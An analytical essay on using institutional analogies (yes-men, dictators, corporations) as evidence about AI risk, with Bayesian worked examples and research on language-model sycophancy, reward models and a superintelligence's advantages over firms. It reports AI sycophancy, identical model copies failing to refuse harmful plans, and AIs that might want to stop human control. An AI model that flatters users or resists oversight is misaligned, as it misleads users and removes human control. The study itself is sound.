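Stephen Hawking calculated in 1975 that black holes should give off heat radiation. The radiation from any black hole that astronomers have found would be far too weak to detect against the microwaves that fill space. In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying a moving fluid instead. Where a fluid flows faster than sound travels through it, sound can't escape upstream, much as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for this "dumb hole" have the same form as Hawking's, and they predict similar radiation made of sound. Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting it in 2016 in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave collectively.

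Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that such an experiment could confirm that real black holes radiate. The method, which they call analogue simulation, requires both matching equations and an argument that the physics at very short wavelengths hardly affects the radiation in either system. The argument is needed because Hawking's calculation involves waves so short that known physics probably breaks down, and Unruh's involves sound waves shorter than the gaps between molecules. Unruh and Schützhold had offered an argument in 2005 that holds under certain conditions.

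*Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) puts this reasoning into Bayesian form. Let X be the claim that the fine details don't matter. If X is true, Hawking's model of black holes and the similar model of fluids are both more likely to be right. Detecting the radiation in a fluid raises the probability of X, which raises the probability that Hawking's model is right. Without X or another assumption connecting the two systems, the experiment should not change what we believe about black holes.

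As an invented example, suppose X has a probability of 0.6, and Hawking's model has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false. Before the experiment, the model's probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the experiment is twice as likely to succeed when X is true, success raises the probability of X to 0.75 and the model's probability to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. An experiment on a fluid can show that anything the theory describes accurately will radiate. But physicists wanted to know whether the theory describes real black holes, which an experiment on a fluid can't show. The Bayesian version assumes less, but it still assumes that X bears on black holes.

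Crowther and colleagues compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist might give a probability of 0.75 to the principle that anything with the right organisation is conscious, while a dualist might give it 0.01. If each conscious human we observe raises that probability a little, observing enough humans should make even the dualist more confident that the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. The dualist will object that observing humans doesn't address the question at all.

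Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think this objection would also rule out inferences we should accept. When Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from its shadows, nobody had confirmed that light travels in straight lines there, yet his observations supported his conclusion. Astronomers also predict the properties of distant stars from those of nearer ones. Nappo and Cangiotti agree, however, that the arguments about fine details are too weak to support much confidence. They think the experiments give some evidence, though limited, because fluids and black holes are physically similar in relevant ways, much as mice and people are.

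Institutional analogies are open to the same objection. Studying more companies can't establish that the findings apply to AI systems. We need a separate reason to think so, such as a theorem that covers both, a similar process that shaped both, habits the AI learned from human text, or the AI's place inside a human organisation. If we have such a reason, even an uncertain one, the evidence should still shift our beliefs, though Crowther and colleagues' objection limits how far.

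### Putting a number on it

The arithmetic for black holes also works for institutions:

P = q·p + (1 − q)·b

Here P is the probability that the AI system will fail in a certain way, and q is the probability that it shares the institution's mechanism. The system fails with probability p if it shares the mechanism and with probability b if it doesn't. We have to estimate b from other evidence. The table uses p = 0.7 and b = 0.2.

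| Chance that the mechanism is shared (q) | Chance of failure (P) | Change due to the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The analogy changes P by q(p − b), so when q is small, the details of the institution's failure hardly matter. With q at 0.05, choosing a worse institution, so that p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, adds only one percentage point to P. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.3 adds 12.5 points. Writers who want to persuade us should therefore say less about corporate scandals and more about why an AI system would share their cause.

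If a critic completely refutes an analogy, q drops to 0 and P falls to b, not to zero. An AI system with nothing in common with a corporation may still fail for reasons of its own. The formula also covers reassuring analogies, in which p is lower than b. For example, we might put the chance of failure at 0.4 without the analogy, and at 0.1 if an institution's safeguards work the same way for AI. If there is a 0.3 chance that they do, the estimate falls to 0.31.

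The formula is crude because it treats the mechanism as either shared or not and takes p as given, although a shared mechanism may be weaker or stronger in an AI system. The bigger problem is that people can reasonably disagree about q. If the defensible values range from 0.05 to 0.6, P could be anything from 0.225 to 0.50.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2026) examines how physicists handle this problem when they study gravitational waves from colliding black holes. Early estimates of the black holes' masses and spins depended heavily on the physicists' starting assumptions. When physicists later replaced those assumptions with statistics from many collisions, the estimated mass in one event fell from 45 to 38 times that of the sun. The same event had seemed to rule out a net spin of zero, but it no longer did. Physicists treat a result this sensitive to assumptions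 as a reason to investigate further, even if it makes a hypothesis much more probable. Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that experiments on dumb holes don't yet confirm anything about black holes.

By that standard, very few institutional analogies confirm anything about AI. If P depends mainly on a guess about q, it makes sense to look for evidence about q, for example by testing whether the mechanism operates in existing models.

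### How writers find their institutions

A writer who draws an analogy also chooses the institution. There are millions of companies, agencies, armies and churches, and some of them have failed in almost any way one could name. A writer who expects AI to deceive people can cite a company that did, and a writer who expects AI to behave well can cite the Federal Reserve. If each could have found a suitable example whether or not their conclusion was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding one should not change anyone's mind.

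Mill's method of counting similarities assumes that the known ones are a random sample, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that arguments from analogy are always partisan. A writer's choice of institution is biased in the same way. This bias doesn't make the example false. The argument can still be strong if the writer also gives good reasons to think that an AI system shares the institution's mechanism, but all of the support must come from those reasons because the match alone provides none.

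One remedy is to choose a class of institutions before looking at how they turned out, and then count the failures. But people will disagree about the class. An AI system that approves loans might belong with banks, government agencies, junior employees or earlier loan software, and each class has its own rate of failure. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. We can't use the failure rates to decide which class is right. We have to ask what causes failures in each class and whether those causes are present in the AI system, so we still have to estimate q.

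Counting also goes wrong if it leaves out the institutions that did not fail. Investigators write long reports on disasters but seldom write any on uneventful years. Suppose that inquiries into 20 disasters find pressure to meet deadlines in 18 of them. If 90% of similar organisations without disasters were also under such pressure, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and deadline pressure is no evidence of higher risk. If only 30% were, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The disaster reports are the same in both cases, so calculating the ratio also requires data on the organisations without disasters.

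Several analogies for the same conclusion make an argument stronger than one would only if they rest on different mechanisms. Suppose a writer compares AI systems to a company, a school and a police force. If the three institutions failed through three unrelated mechanisms, and an AI system has a 0.3 chance of sharing each, the chance that it shares at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. If all three failed because they rewarded staff for meeting a numerical target, there is only one mechanism to share, and the chance is still 0.3.

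Dardashti and colleagues prove a related result about dumb holes. Each success in a different kind of fluid or other medium raises the probability of X, and with it the probability of Hawking's model. The model's total gain can never exceed the probability that X is false multiplied by the difference X makes to the model's probability. With the numbers used earlier, the limit is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the probability of Hawking's model can rise from 0.58 to at most 0.90. One success brings it to 0.70, a second to about 0.79 and a third to about 0.84.

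Examples from more human institutions may add even less evidence than experiments on more fluids. When physicists switch from a condensate to a beam of light, they change the material, so another success is real evidence that the material doesn't matter. A writer who adds the example of a school to that of a company is still describing institutions made of people. The school may strengthen the case that targets distort human behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether targets would distort the behaviour of something that isn't human.

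### The case against analogies about AI risk

One critic of writing on AI risk thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies. Writers have compared AI to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and corporations. The critic objects that these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, but give readers the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of them. They can give this impression even when the writer meant only to illustrate a point.

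The critic mainly objects to how analogies are selected. Some people compare training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young and still maul its owner as an adult. The comparison shows that a well-raised creature could turn dangerous. It doesn't show that this is likely, because it gives no reason to think that AI systems are more like chimpanzees than like golden retrievers. Similarly, those who expect AI systems to pursue unintended goals often point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. They could have compared training to what a person learns in a lifetime, which might suggest a different conclusion.

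The critic accepts analogies that explain a new concept or give readers a picture to remember. An analogy can also serve as one example from a reference class, but the writer should search for all the relevant examples, not just those that suit the conclusion. For everything else, the critic recommends direct arguments about how AI systems work.

Several people replied that analogies are worth keeping for explanation, because most readers need something concrete and a good comparison quickly reveals where two people's assumptions differ. The chimpanzee, for instance, helps explain why kind treatment might not be enough to produce a kind AI. The critic had already accepted this use, and answered that the comparison shows only that appearances could deceive us, not that they do. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because those who replied were defending analogies as explanations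 and the critic was attacking them as evidence.

Another suggestion was to pair each analogy with a rival and explain where AI falls between the two. This would help with selection, but only if the rival is serious. In the interview that popularised the chimpanzee analogy, the speakers considered the alternative that AI is a designed tool like Google Maps, but the critic replied that well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way. It would be fairer to let the people who disagree choose the rival.

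The hardest reply to answer is that the critic has nothing better to offer. Nobody has a working theory of how future AI systems will think, so even a forecast presented as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends rests on intuition, and its assumptions may be harder to see than an analogy's. This reply has some merit. Extrapolation has its own q in the formula, because a present-day language model is to a superintelligent AI roughly what a fluid is to a black hole. That q is probably higher than the q for a corporation if developers build the later system by similar methods, and it will fall as those methods change.

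## Seven questions to ask, worked on the case of the flattered superior

People will go on arguing from institutions to AI as long as they have no better evidence about future systems. Seven questions, drawn from the theories of analogy and causal transfer, help to judge such an argument:

1. Is the finding about the institution true, and how often does it hold?
2. What mechanism produces it, and on what premises?
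3. Which AI system is the target?
4. Does each premise hold there?
5. Has anyone observed the intermediate steps of the mechanism in the target?
6. How did the writer choose the analogy?
7. Does the conclusion claim only what the match supports?

The last question needs a scale, because an analogy can support four grades of conclusion:

- **Hypothesis:** The AI system may behave like the institution, and it is worth finding out.
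- **Direction:** A certain condition will make the behaviour more common, or less.
- **Size:** The behaviour will occur at a certain rate, or change by a certain amount.
- **Remedy:** What helps in the institution will help with the AI system. This requires the two to share the part of the mechanism that the remedy acts on.

The example here is the argument that AI assistants will tell users what they want to hear, because subordinates do this to managers and autocrats. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy* in language models. It includes agreeing with a user's false belief, giving up a correct answer under pressure, and approving of whatever the user has done. Unlike most institutional analogies, this one has a conclusion that researchers have already tested on many AI systems.

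### Is the finding true, and how often does it hold?

In late 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu condemned unrest in another city from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had gathered a crowd, and he apparently expected it to cheer, as a crowd in the same square had in 1968. It jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to show how little a feared ruler may know about public opinion. Ronald Wintrobe, who named the dilemma, gives the example of the emperor Nero in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012). Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did and often entered musical contests, but an emperor learns little about his playing from winning them.

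These stories show that powerful people sometimes hear only what pleases them, but not how often this happens. Historians have less reason to record the rulers whose advisers contradicted them. A commenter on *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, asks whether yes-men are a widespread problem. Where the commenter had worked, disagreeing with management was more fashionable, perhaps because engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses.

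So the finding is true of some subordinates, at an unknown rate. That is enough to suggest a hypothesis about AI systems, but it gives us no rate to apply to them.

### What mechanism produces it, and on what premises?

The economist Canice Prendergast explained yes-men without assuming that anyone is timid or dishonest. In the model of Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, they appear because firms have to pay for effort that they can judge only subjectively. As Overcoming Bias restates it, the model works like this:

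1. A manager needs to know some quantity, X, such as how many months a project will take. An employee can investigate and arrive at an estimate, S, which is more accurate the harder the employee works.
2. The manager has a rougher estimate, B. Nobody will ever learn anything more about X, so the manager can judge the employee's report only by comparing it with B.
3. The manager therefore pays more for reports that are closer to B. This does encourage effort, because a careful estimate of X will usually be closer to B than a careless one.
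4. The employee also picks up a hint, G, about what the manager thinks. The best-paid report is now the employee's best guess about B, not about X, so it shifts from S towards G.

An invented example shows how far it shifts. Suppose pay falls with the square of the distance between the report and B, the errors in the three estimates are independent and normally distributed, and nobody knows anything else about X. The best-paid report is then

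(1 − w) × S + w × G, where w = (σ²S + σ²B) / (σ²S + σ²B + σ²G)

Each σ² is the variance of an error: the employee's in estimating X, the manager's in estimating X, and the hint's in indicating B. Say the employee's investigation points to 12 months, and the hint is office gossip that puts the manager's estimate at 6. If the variances are 1, 3 and 4, w is 0.5 and the employee reports 9 months. If the gossip is less reliable, with a variance of 12, the employee reports 10.5. If the manager announces the estimate of 6 months, the hint's variance is zero and the employee reports 6, whatever the investigation found.

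Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. But *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a suitable contract can secure both. A post on Overcoming Bias also objects that a manager in Prendergast's model ought to hide B until the last moment, whereas real bosses of yes-men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that these bosses do so because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

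Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma depends on fear instead of pay. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare to criticise him, so the less he knows about what they think. Gehlbach and colleagues turn this into a formal model. A popular ruler always appears popular, and an unpopular one appears popular with probability q. Repression raises q, because people hide their opinions when the punishment for speaking up outweighs their discomfort at lying. If the ruler was popular with probability p before anyone cheered, the probability after the cheering is

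p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

When p is 0.4, cheering raises the probability to 0.87 if q is 0.1, but only to about 0.45 if q is 0.8, in which case the ruler has learned almost nothing.

Wintrobe inferred that the more powerful a dictator is, the more he has to fear. Gehlbach and colleagues find that this doesn't follow, because repression also makes it easier to put down a revolt. In their model, a very repressive ruler calls out the security forces whatever the crowd shouts, and a mild one can believe the crowd. A ruler in between may risk trusting the crowd's cheers, and sometimes loses power because they were insincere, as Ceauşescu did.

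### Which AI system is the target?

The prediction that "AI assistants" will flatter people covers systems that behave quite differently. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in long conversations and found that the share each model failed by being sycophantic ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that many of the ten models it covers were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) shows that even the same model's sycophancy can differ between a company's chat website and the interface that programmers use.

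The yes-man analogy reasonably applies to a chat assistant trained partly on human ratings, when it is talking with a user who has revealed an opinion. It applies much less to a model trained only to predict text, or to a coding agent rewarded for passing automatic tests.

It also matters who fills the manager's role. In an office, the same person asks the question, judges the answer and influences the employee's pay. With an AI assistant, the user asks the question, but someone else may rate answers for training, and the developer decides how much the ratings count.

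### Does each premise hold there?

| Premise | Comes from | Does it hold for the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can't check the answer against the truth | Yes-man model | Often, for advice and opinions; much less for mathematics or code |
| The judge prefers answers close to a known opinion | Yes-man model | Partly; it depends on who rates |
| The speaker can guess that opinion | Yes-man model | Usually, since users often state it |
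| Approval encourages the speaker to give similar answers | Yes-man model | Yes, through training instead of pay |
| The speaker fears punishment | Dictator's dilemma | Nothing in the rating process requires it |

The assistant fits one premise better than many employees do, because a user may write "I think the answer is X", while those employees have to infer the manager's opinion from gossip. The user's statement corresponds to a hint with no error, which in the formula for the best-paid report moves the report all the way to the manager's view.

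It is less certain that raters prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons why they might. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the mistaken belief and mark the correction as wrong. The second reason resembles what happens in the yes-man model, and it should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. The paper offers this as an untested conjecture.

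Experiments with users give some support to the first reason. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises a study of 2,405 participants that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a dispute. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again. People who react this way will probably also rate the AI highly.

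Training on ratings does not depend on fear. A threat silences citizens because they foresee punishment and keep quiet about an opinion they hold. A low rating could also be called a punishment, since it makes similar answers less likely in future, but training makes well-rated answers more probable whether or not anything in the model anticipates a rating. A model may still have learned from novels and histories to write like a frightened courtier, and researchers could test for this by adding threats to its instructions and then removing them.

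### Has anyone observed the intermediate steps?

If the yes-man mechanism operates in an assistant, raters should prefer agreement, the reward model (the network that learns to predict their choices) should score agreement higher, and training on those scores should make the assistant agree more. Researchers have studied each step.

On the first, Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

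For the second step, Shapira and colleagues took questions with a user's wrong belief added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a related test of five reward models on questions where they had scored the right answer above a wrong one. When the user suggested the wrong answer, it received the higher score in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

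The third step follows from how training uses the scores. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with some false belief 40% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, the new rate of agreement is

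(0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6) ≈ 0.64

If corrections score one point higher instead, the rate falls to about 0.20. So the same training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of answer scores higher. It also has little effect if the model almost never agrees with the belief before training. From a starting rate of 1%, the first calculation gives less than 3%.

Shapira and colleagues checked this by having a model write several answers to each question and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy where the reward model favoured agreement and less where it favoured correction.

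The same mechanism seems to have appeared in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It started to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The people who asked the questions also judged the answers, as the manager does in the yes-man model.

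Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company overruled them because the users who tried the update liked it. The case is still weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

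The strongest evidence against the rating mechanism as the main cause comes from models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, all small, for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and siding with the user in personal matters. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewards verifiable answers, where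 there should be no rater to please.

This is consistent with the experiments with reward models, which show that ratings can increase sycophancy but not that they produce most of it. Ratings may also have had an indirect influence, because many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that sycophancy can spread from model to model in a similar way. The researchers trained student models on pairs of answers written by two teacher models. The more sycophantic the teacher of the preferred answers was relative to the other teacher, the more sycophantic the student became, even though the answers were on neutral subjects. An assistant that learned sycophancy this way resembles a trainee who has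 copied a yes-man more than it resembles the yes-man.

Evidence from inside the models complicates the analogy further. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user states an opinion, the opinion biases the model's retrieval of an answer. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different components suppress the correct answer that the model has already given. The first process is more like the manager's opinion distorting the employee's investigation, while the second resembles an employee who works out an estimate of 12 months and reports 9. Training on ratings could strengthen either process, but a remedy for one may not work on the other.

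### How did the writer choose the analogy?

Anyone who compares assistants to yes-men today already knows that assistants flatter people. If assistants had turned out to be blunt, the same writer could have compared them to auditors, so the match adds no support for the analogy.

A fairer test is whether the analogy predicts something that nobody knew when it was chosen. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is a good candidate for such a prediction. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same questions. The people who asked the questions would rate one copy's answers, and strangers would rate the other's. If the yes-man mechanism matters, the first copy should become more sycophantic than the second.

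Research on competition between employees suggests another prediction. Cummins and Nyman (2013) modeled employees who compete for rewards based on their rank. In their model, competition can turn employees into yes-men, and paying each of them under an individual contract eases the problem. Raters of AI answers often choose the better of two, which is a similar contest, so scoring each answer separately might reduce sycophancy. But the resemblance is loose, because both answers may come from the same AI model, in which case there are no rival employees. The prediction is therefore only a reason to run an experiment.

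### Does the conclusion claim only what the match supports?

The analogy is a good source of hypotheses. Someone who knew only the yes-man model and roughly how developers train assistants would have had good reason to test the assistants for sycophancy.

It also supports a narrow conclusion about direction. If raters favour agreement and the reward model learns that preference, training the assistant harder on the reward model's scores will make it agree more. The broader claim that training on human ratings makes assistants more sycophantic is too strong, since the sycophancy score rose in fewer than half of Yang and colleagues' comparisons.

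The analogy doesn't support any claim about how much assistants flatter. Nobody has a rate for employees that we could apply to assistants, and the rates for assistants come from testing assistants. Lee reports that in Cheng and colleagues' study, people approved of what the writer of a post had done 39% of the time, and eleven AI models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. But the people were not the writers' subordinates, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant flatters more than a yes-man does.

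Praise from someone who would have praised you anyway is weak evidence, whatever their reason, so this part of the dictator's dilemma applies to assistants even without fear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average. Suppose an assistant does this and always agrees with correct beliefs. A user who is 50% sure of something and hears the assistant agree should then be only about 61% sure (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.637)). At the highest rate in the experiment, 95.1%, the figure is 51%.

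The difference between ratings and fear matters most when choosing a remedy. The website Living Economics links yes-men to the fear of losing one's job, and defends job security for professors on the ground that controversial ideas would not survive without it. As with the AI sales agent, job security won't help if the assistant's behaviour doesn't come from fear.

Remedies that weaken the link between approval and reward are more likely to work. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) argues that firms with biased supervisors will make pay less sensitive to performance and rely more on bureaucratic rules. A developer can similarly give users' ratings less weight, or have strangers do the rating. OpenAI's update had instead strengthened the link. The drawbacks differ, however, because a firm that stops paying for approval may get less effort, whereas a developer who ignores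 ratings loses information about which answers people find useful.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest change that would prevent training on the scores from increasing sycophancy. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief only by implication. It also leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training on the scores. If Yang and colleagues' results hold for larger models, most of the problem would remain, and developers would also have to change the example answers and other earlier training data.

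The simplest remedy, telling the AI system to put accuracy first, does not come from the analogy. In the *FIGS* experiment, this instruction cut GPT-6-Astra's rate of sycophantic failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The models also became colder, and Gemini's rate of failures for coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. In the yes-man model, the same instruction would not affect an employee, because the employee's pay would still depend on agreeing with the manager.

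## Corporations as a model for superintelligence

Researchers could test the comparison between assistants and yes-men because the assistants already exist. Nobody can yet test a comparison with a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Some writers compare a superintelligence to a corporation to argue that groups can pursue harmful aims that none of their members has. Others use the comparison to argue that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a corporation, or that we should worry about corporations instead.

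### Aims that belong to no member

Stross (2017) joked that companies are a form of AI, invented some time between 1553 and 1844, when Britain set up a register of companies. His serious point was that a company's aims don't depend much on who works there. It replaces employees who stop doing their jobs, much as a body replaces its cells. Even chief executives have to go if they damage the company.

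The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a more precise account of how a group can have aims of its own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings accordingly. He argues that firms and states are agents because social scientists can't make sense of what they do without attributing goals to them. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because attributing a goal to the crowd doesn't help explain what it does. List calls group agents "special cases of AI systems", with people in place of electronics.

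Results about voting support the idea that a group's view need not be an average of its members' views. In the following invented example, three directors are deciding whether to launch a product. They vote separately on whether it is safe, legal and profitable, and the company's rule is to launch if it is all three.

| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
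| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company launches the product even though every director opposes the launch. Voting on the launch itself would avoid this, but then the company would officially hold that the product is safe, legal and profitable, and that these three things are enough for a launch, while refusing to launch. List cites impossibility theorems that generalise the problem: a group can't always keep its views consistent if it settles each question by looking only at what its members think about that question.

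All three directors may be honest and careful. The people in List's real case behaved less well, but none of them was a villain either. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company, yet nobody was held legally responsible to an extent that seemed to fit the disaster.

Some philosophers doubt that groups really have intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) presents List's account alongside the view that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy with people or for legal convenience. This dispute hardly matters for predicting behaviour, because a company that acts exactly as if it wanted money will cause the same pollution whether or not it really wants it.

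A bigger limitation is that List's definition of an agent is easy to meet. Dogs can meet it too, so we can't use it to predict how dangerous an agent will be. List also acknowledges an important difference between corporations and AI systems: people make up a corporation but only create an AI system. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) discuss the human members of corporations in arguing against inferences from corporate responsibility to the responsibility of AI agents. The fact that corporations are made up of people also explains most of the limits on what they can do.

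### Where corporations fall short of a superintelligence

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, examines whether corporations have each of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous.

Corporations are much more capable than individuals only when they can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in 2010, when the best Go players were still human, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played Go much better than its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large team of people who chose their moves together over the internet. In Arbital's view, business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

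A calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If a company asks 10 people and uses the best idea, its quality will average about 115. With 100 people the average will be 125, and with 1,000 people 132. Even these figures are too high, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas, and because a manager has to recognise the best one, which may look like a mistake if it is much better than anything the manager could have thought of.

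Corporations also can't do any single step faster than the people in them can. They can do many steps at once, but some have to wait for others. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, no number of extra staff can finish it more than ten times as fast as one person. A machine that does every step 100 times as fast finishes the whole project 100 times as fast.

A company also can't do much to improve its own intelligence, because it can reorganise its staff but can't redesign their brains. Arbital points out that very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions about the business. This may be because the bets would embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system, by contrast, might be able to improve the algorithms it thinks with.

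Corporations also differ from a superintelligence in that their members have personal interests that limit what the company does. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object if its goals required killing them. Executives also hold back from lesser crimes because they could go to prison. An executive who had a rival company's chief executive murdered would take the risk personally, while the company would get much of the benefit.

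Finally, every corporation has to deal with other corporations, governments, trading partners and the public, all of them as quick and clever as its own staff. A superintelligence might have no equals. In Arbital's example, the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next one, a small lead by human standards that could become enormous if the leading system thinks fast and improves itself.

Much of this comparison is between real corporations and a hypothetical machine. Arbital's paperclip maximiser wants to kill everyone who opposes it because the example defines it that way. Several of the advantages Arbital lists are qualified with "potentially" or depend on how much an AI system gains by improving itself. The list therefore shows that a superintelligence could differ from a corporation in important ways, but not that developers will build one that does.

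Arbital also argues that corporations don't pursue any single goal consistently, and Stross agrees that they have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. This inconsistency probably isn't what makes them safe, since people are inconsistent too and still organise wars. In an interview in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, discusses the common assumption that a dangerous AI system must have one simple, long-term goal. She thinks AI systems may well have messy and inconsistent goals, as people do, and could still want to stop humans from controlling them.

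### How well the differences fit the AI teams of 2026

Arbital's comparison is with a single powerful system. Developers now also run teams of AI systems, which can have more than a thousand members. Such a team resembles a company more than a paperclip maximiser does, so only some of the differences between corporations and superintelligences apply to it.

| Limit on corporations | Does a large AI team escape it? |
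|---|---|
| Large gains only on work that members can divide | Partly: agents also have to divide the work, but a single agent may already outperform any employee |
| No faster than its members | Yes, because its members read and write much faster than people |
| Cannot redesign its members' minds | Partly: agents can help write the code that trains their successors, but a team at work does not usually change its own parameters |
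| Members would refuse extreme acts | Uncertain: developers train agents to refuse, but copies may all respond alike |
| Rivals of equal strength | No, because several developers have comparable models |

On work that can't be divided, the team's advantage depends more on how good its best agent is than on how many agents it has. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open research question how much more intelligent a group of copies of one language model can become than its individual members. Copies probably have more similar ideas than human colleagues do, which reduces the benefit of asking a thousand of them. But when a computer can check the answer, as with a formal proof, the team can try thousands of ideas and keep one that works, without needing a manager who can recognise a good one.

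Arbital also expected a paperclip maximiser to run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Current teams of AI agents do not cooperate perfectly, since their members have separate contexts and may misunderstand each other even if they are copies.

The most important of these questions for safety is whether the members would refuse. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 employees, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the plan instead needs 100 copies of a model that all respond in the same way, the chance is still 5%. For the same protection, a company would need AI agents that judge plans differently, and giving copies different job titles may not achieve that.

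Real employees are less independent than this calculation assumes. O'Reilly observes that the people who are supposed to restrain a corporation often fail because their pay gives them the same objective as the corporation. Copies of a model also don't always respond identically, because each sees different information. So the difference between employees and copies is smaller than the 99% and 5% figures suggest, but it may still be large.

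### Harm without a malicious member

The conclusion that misaligned collective agents exist does well on the seven questions, mainly because it is such a modest claim. One good example is enough to show that something exists, so we don't need to know how often groups go wrong, and it doesn't matter if a writer has chosen the worst case. The directors' example also has a clear mechanism, in which a group divides a decision into separate questions and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The target must be an AI team, since a single model has no other members whose answers could be combined.

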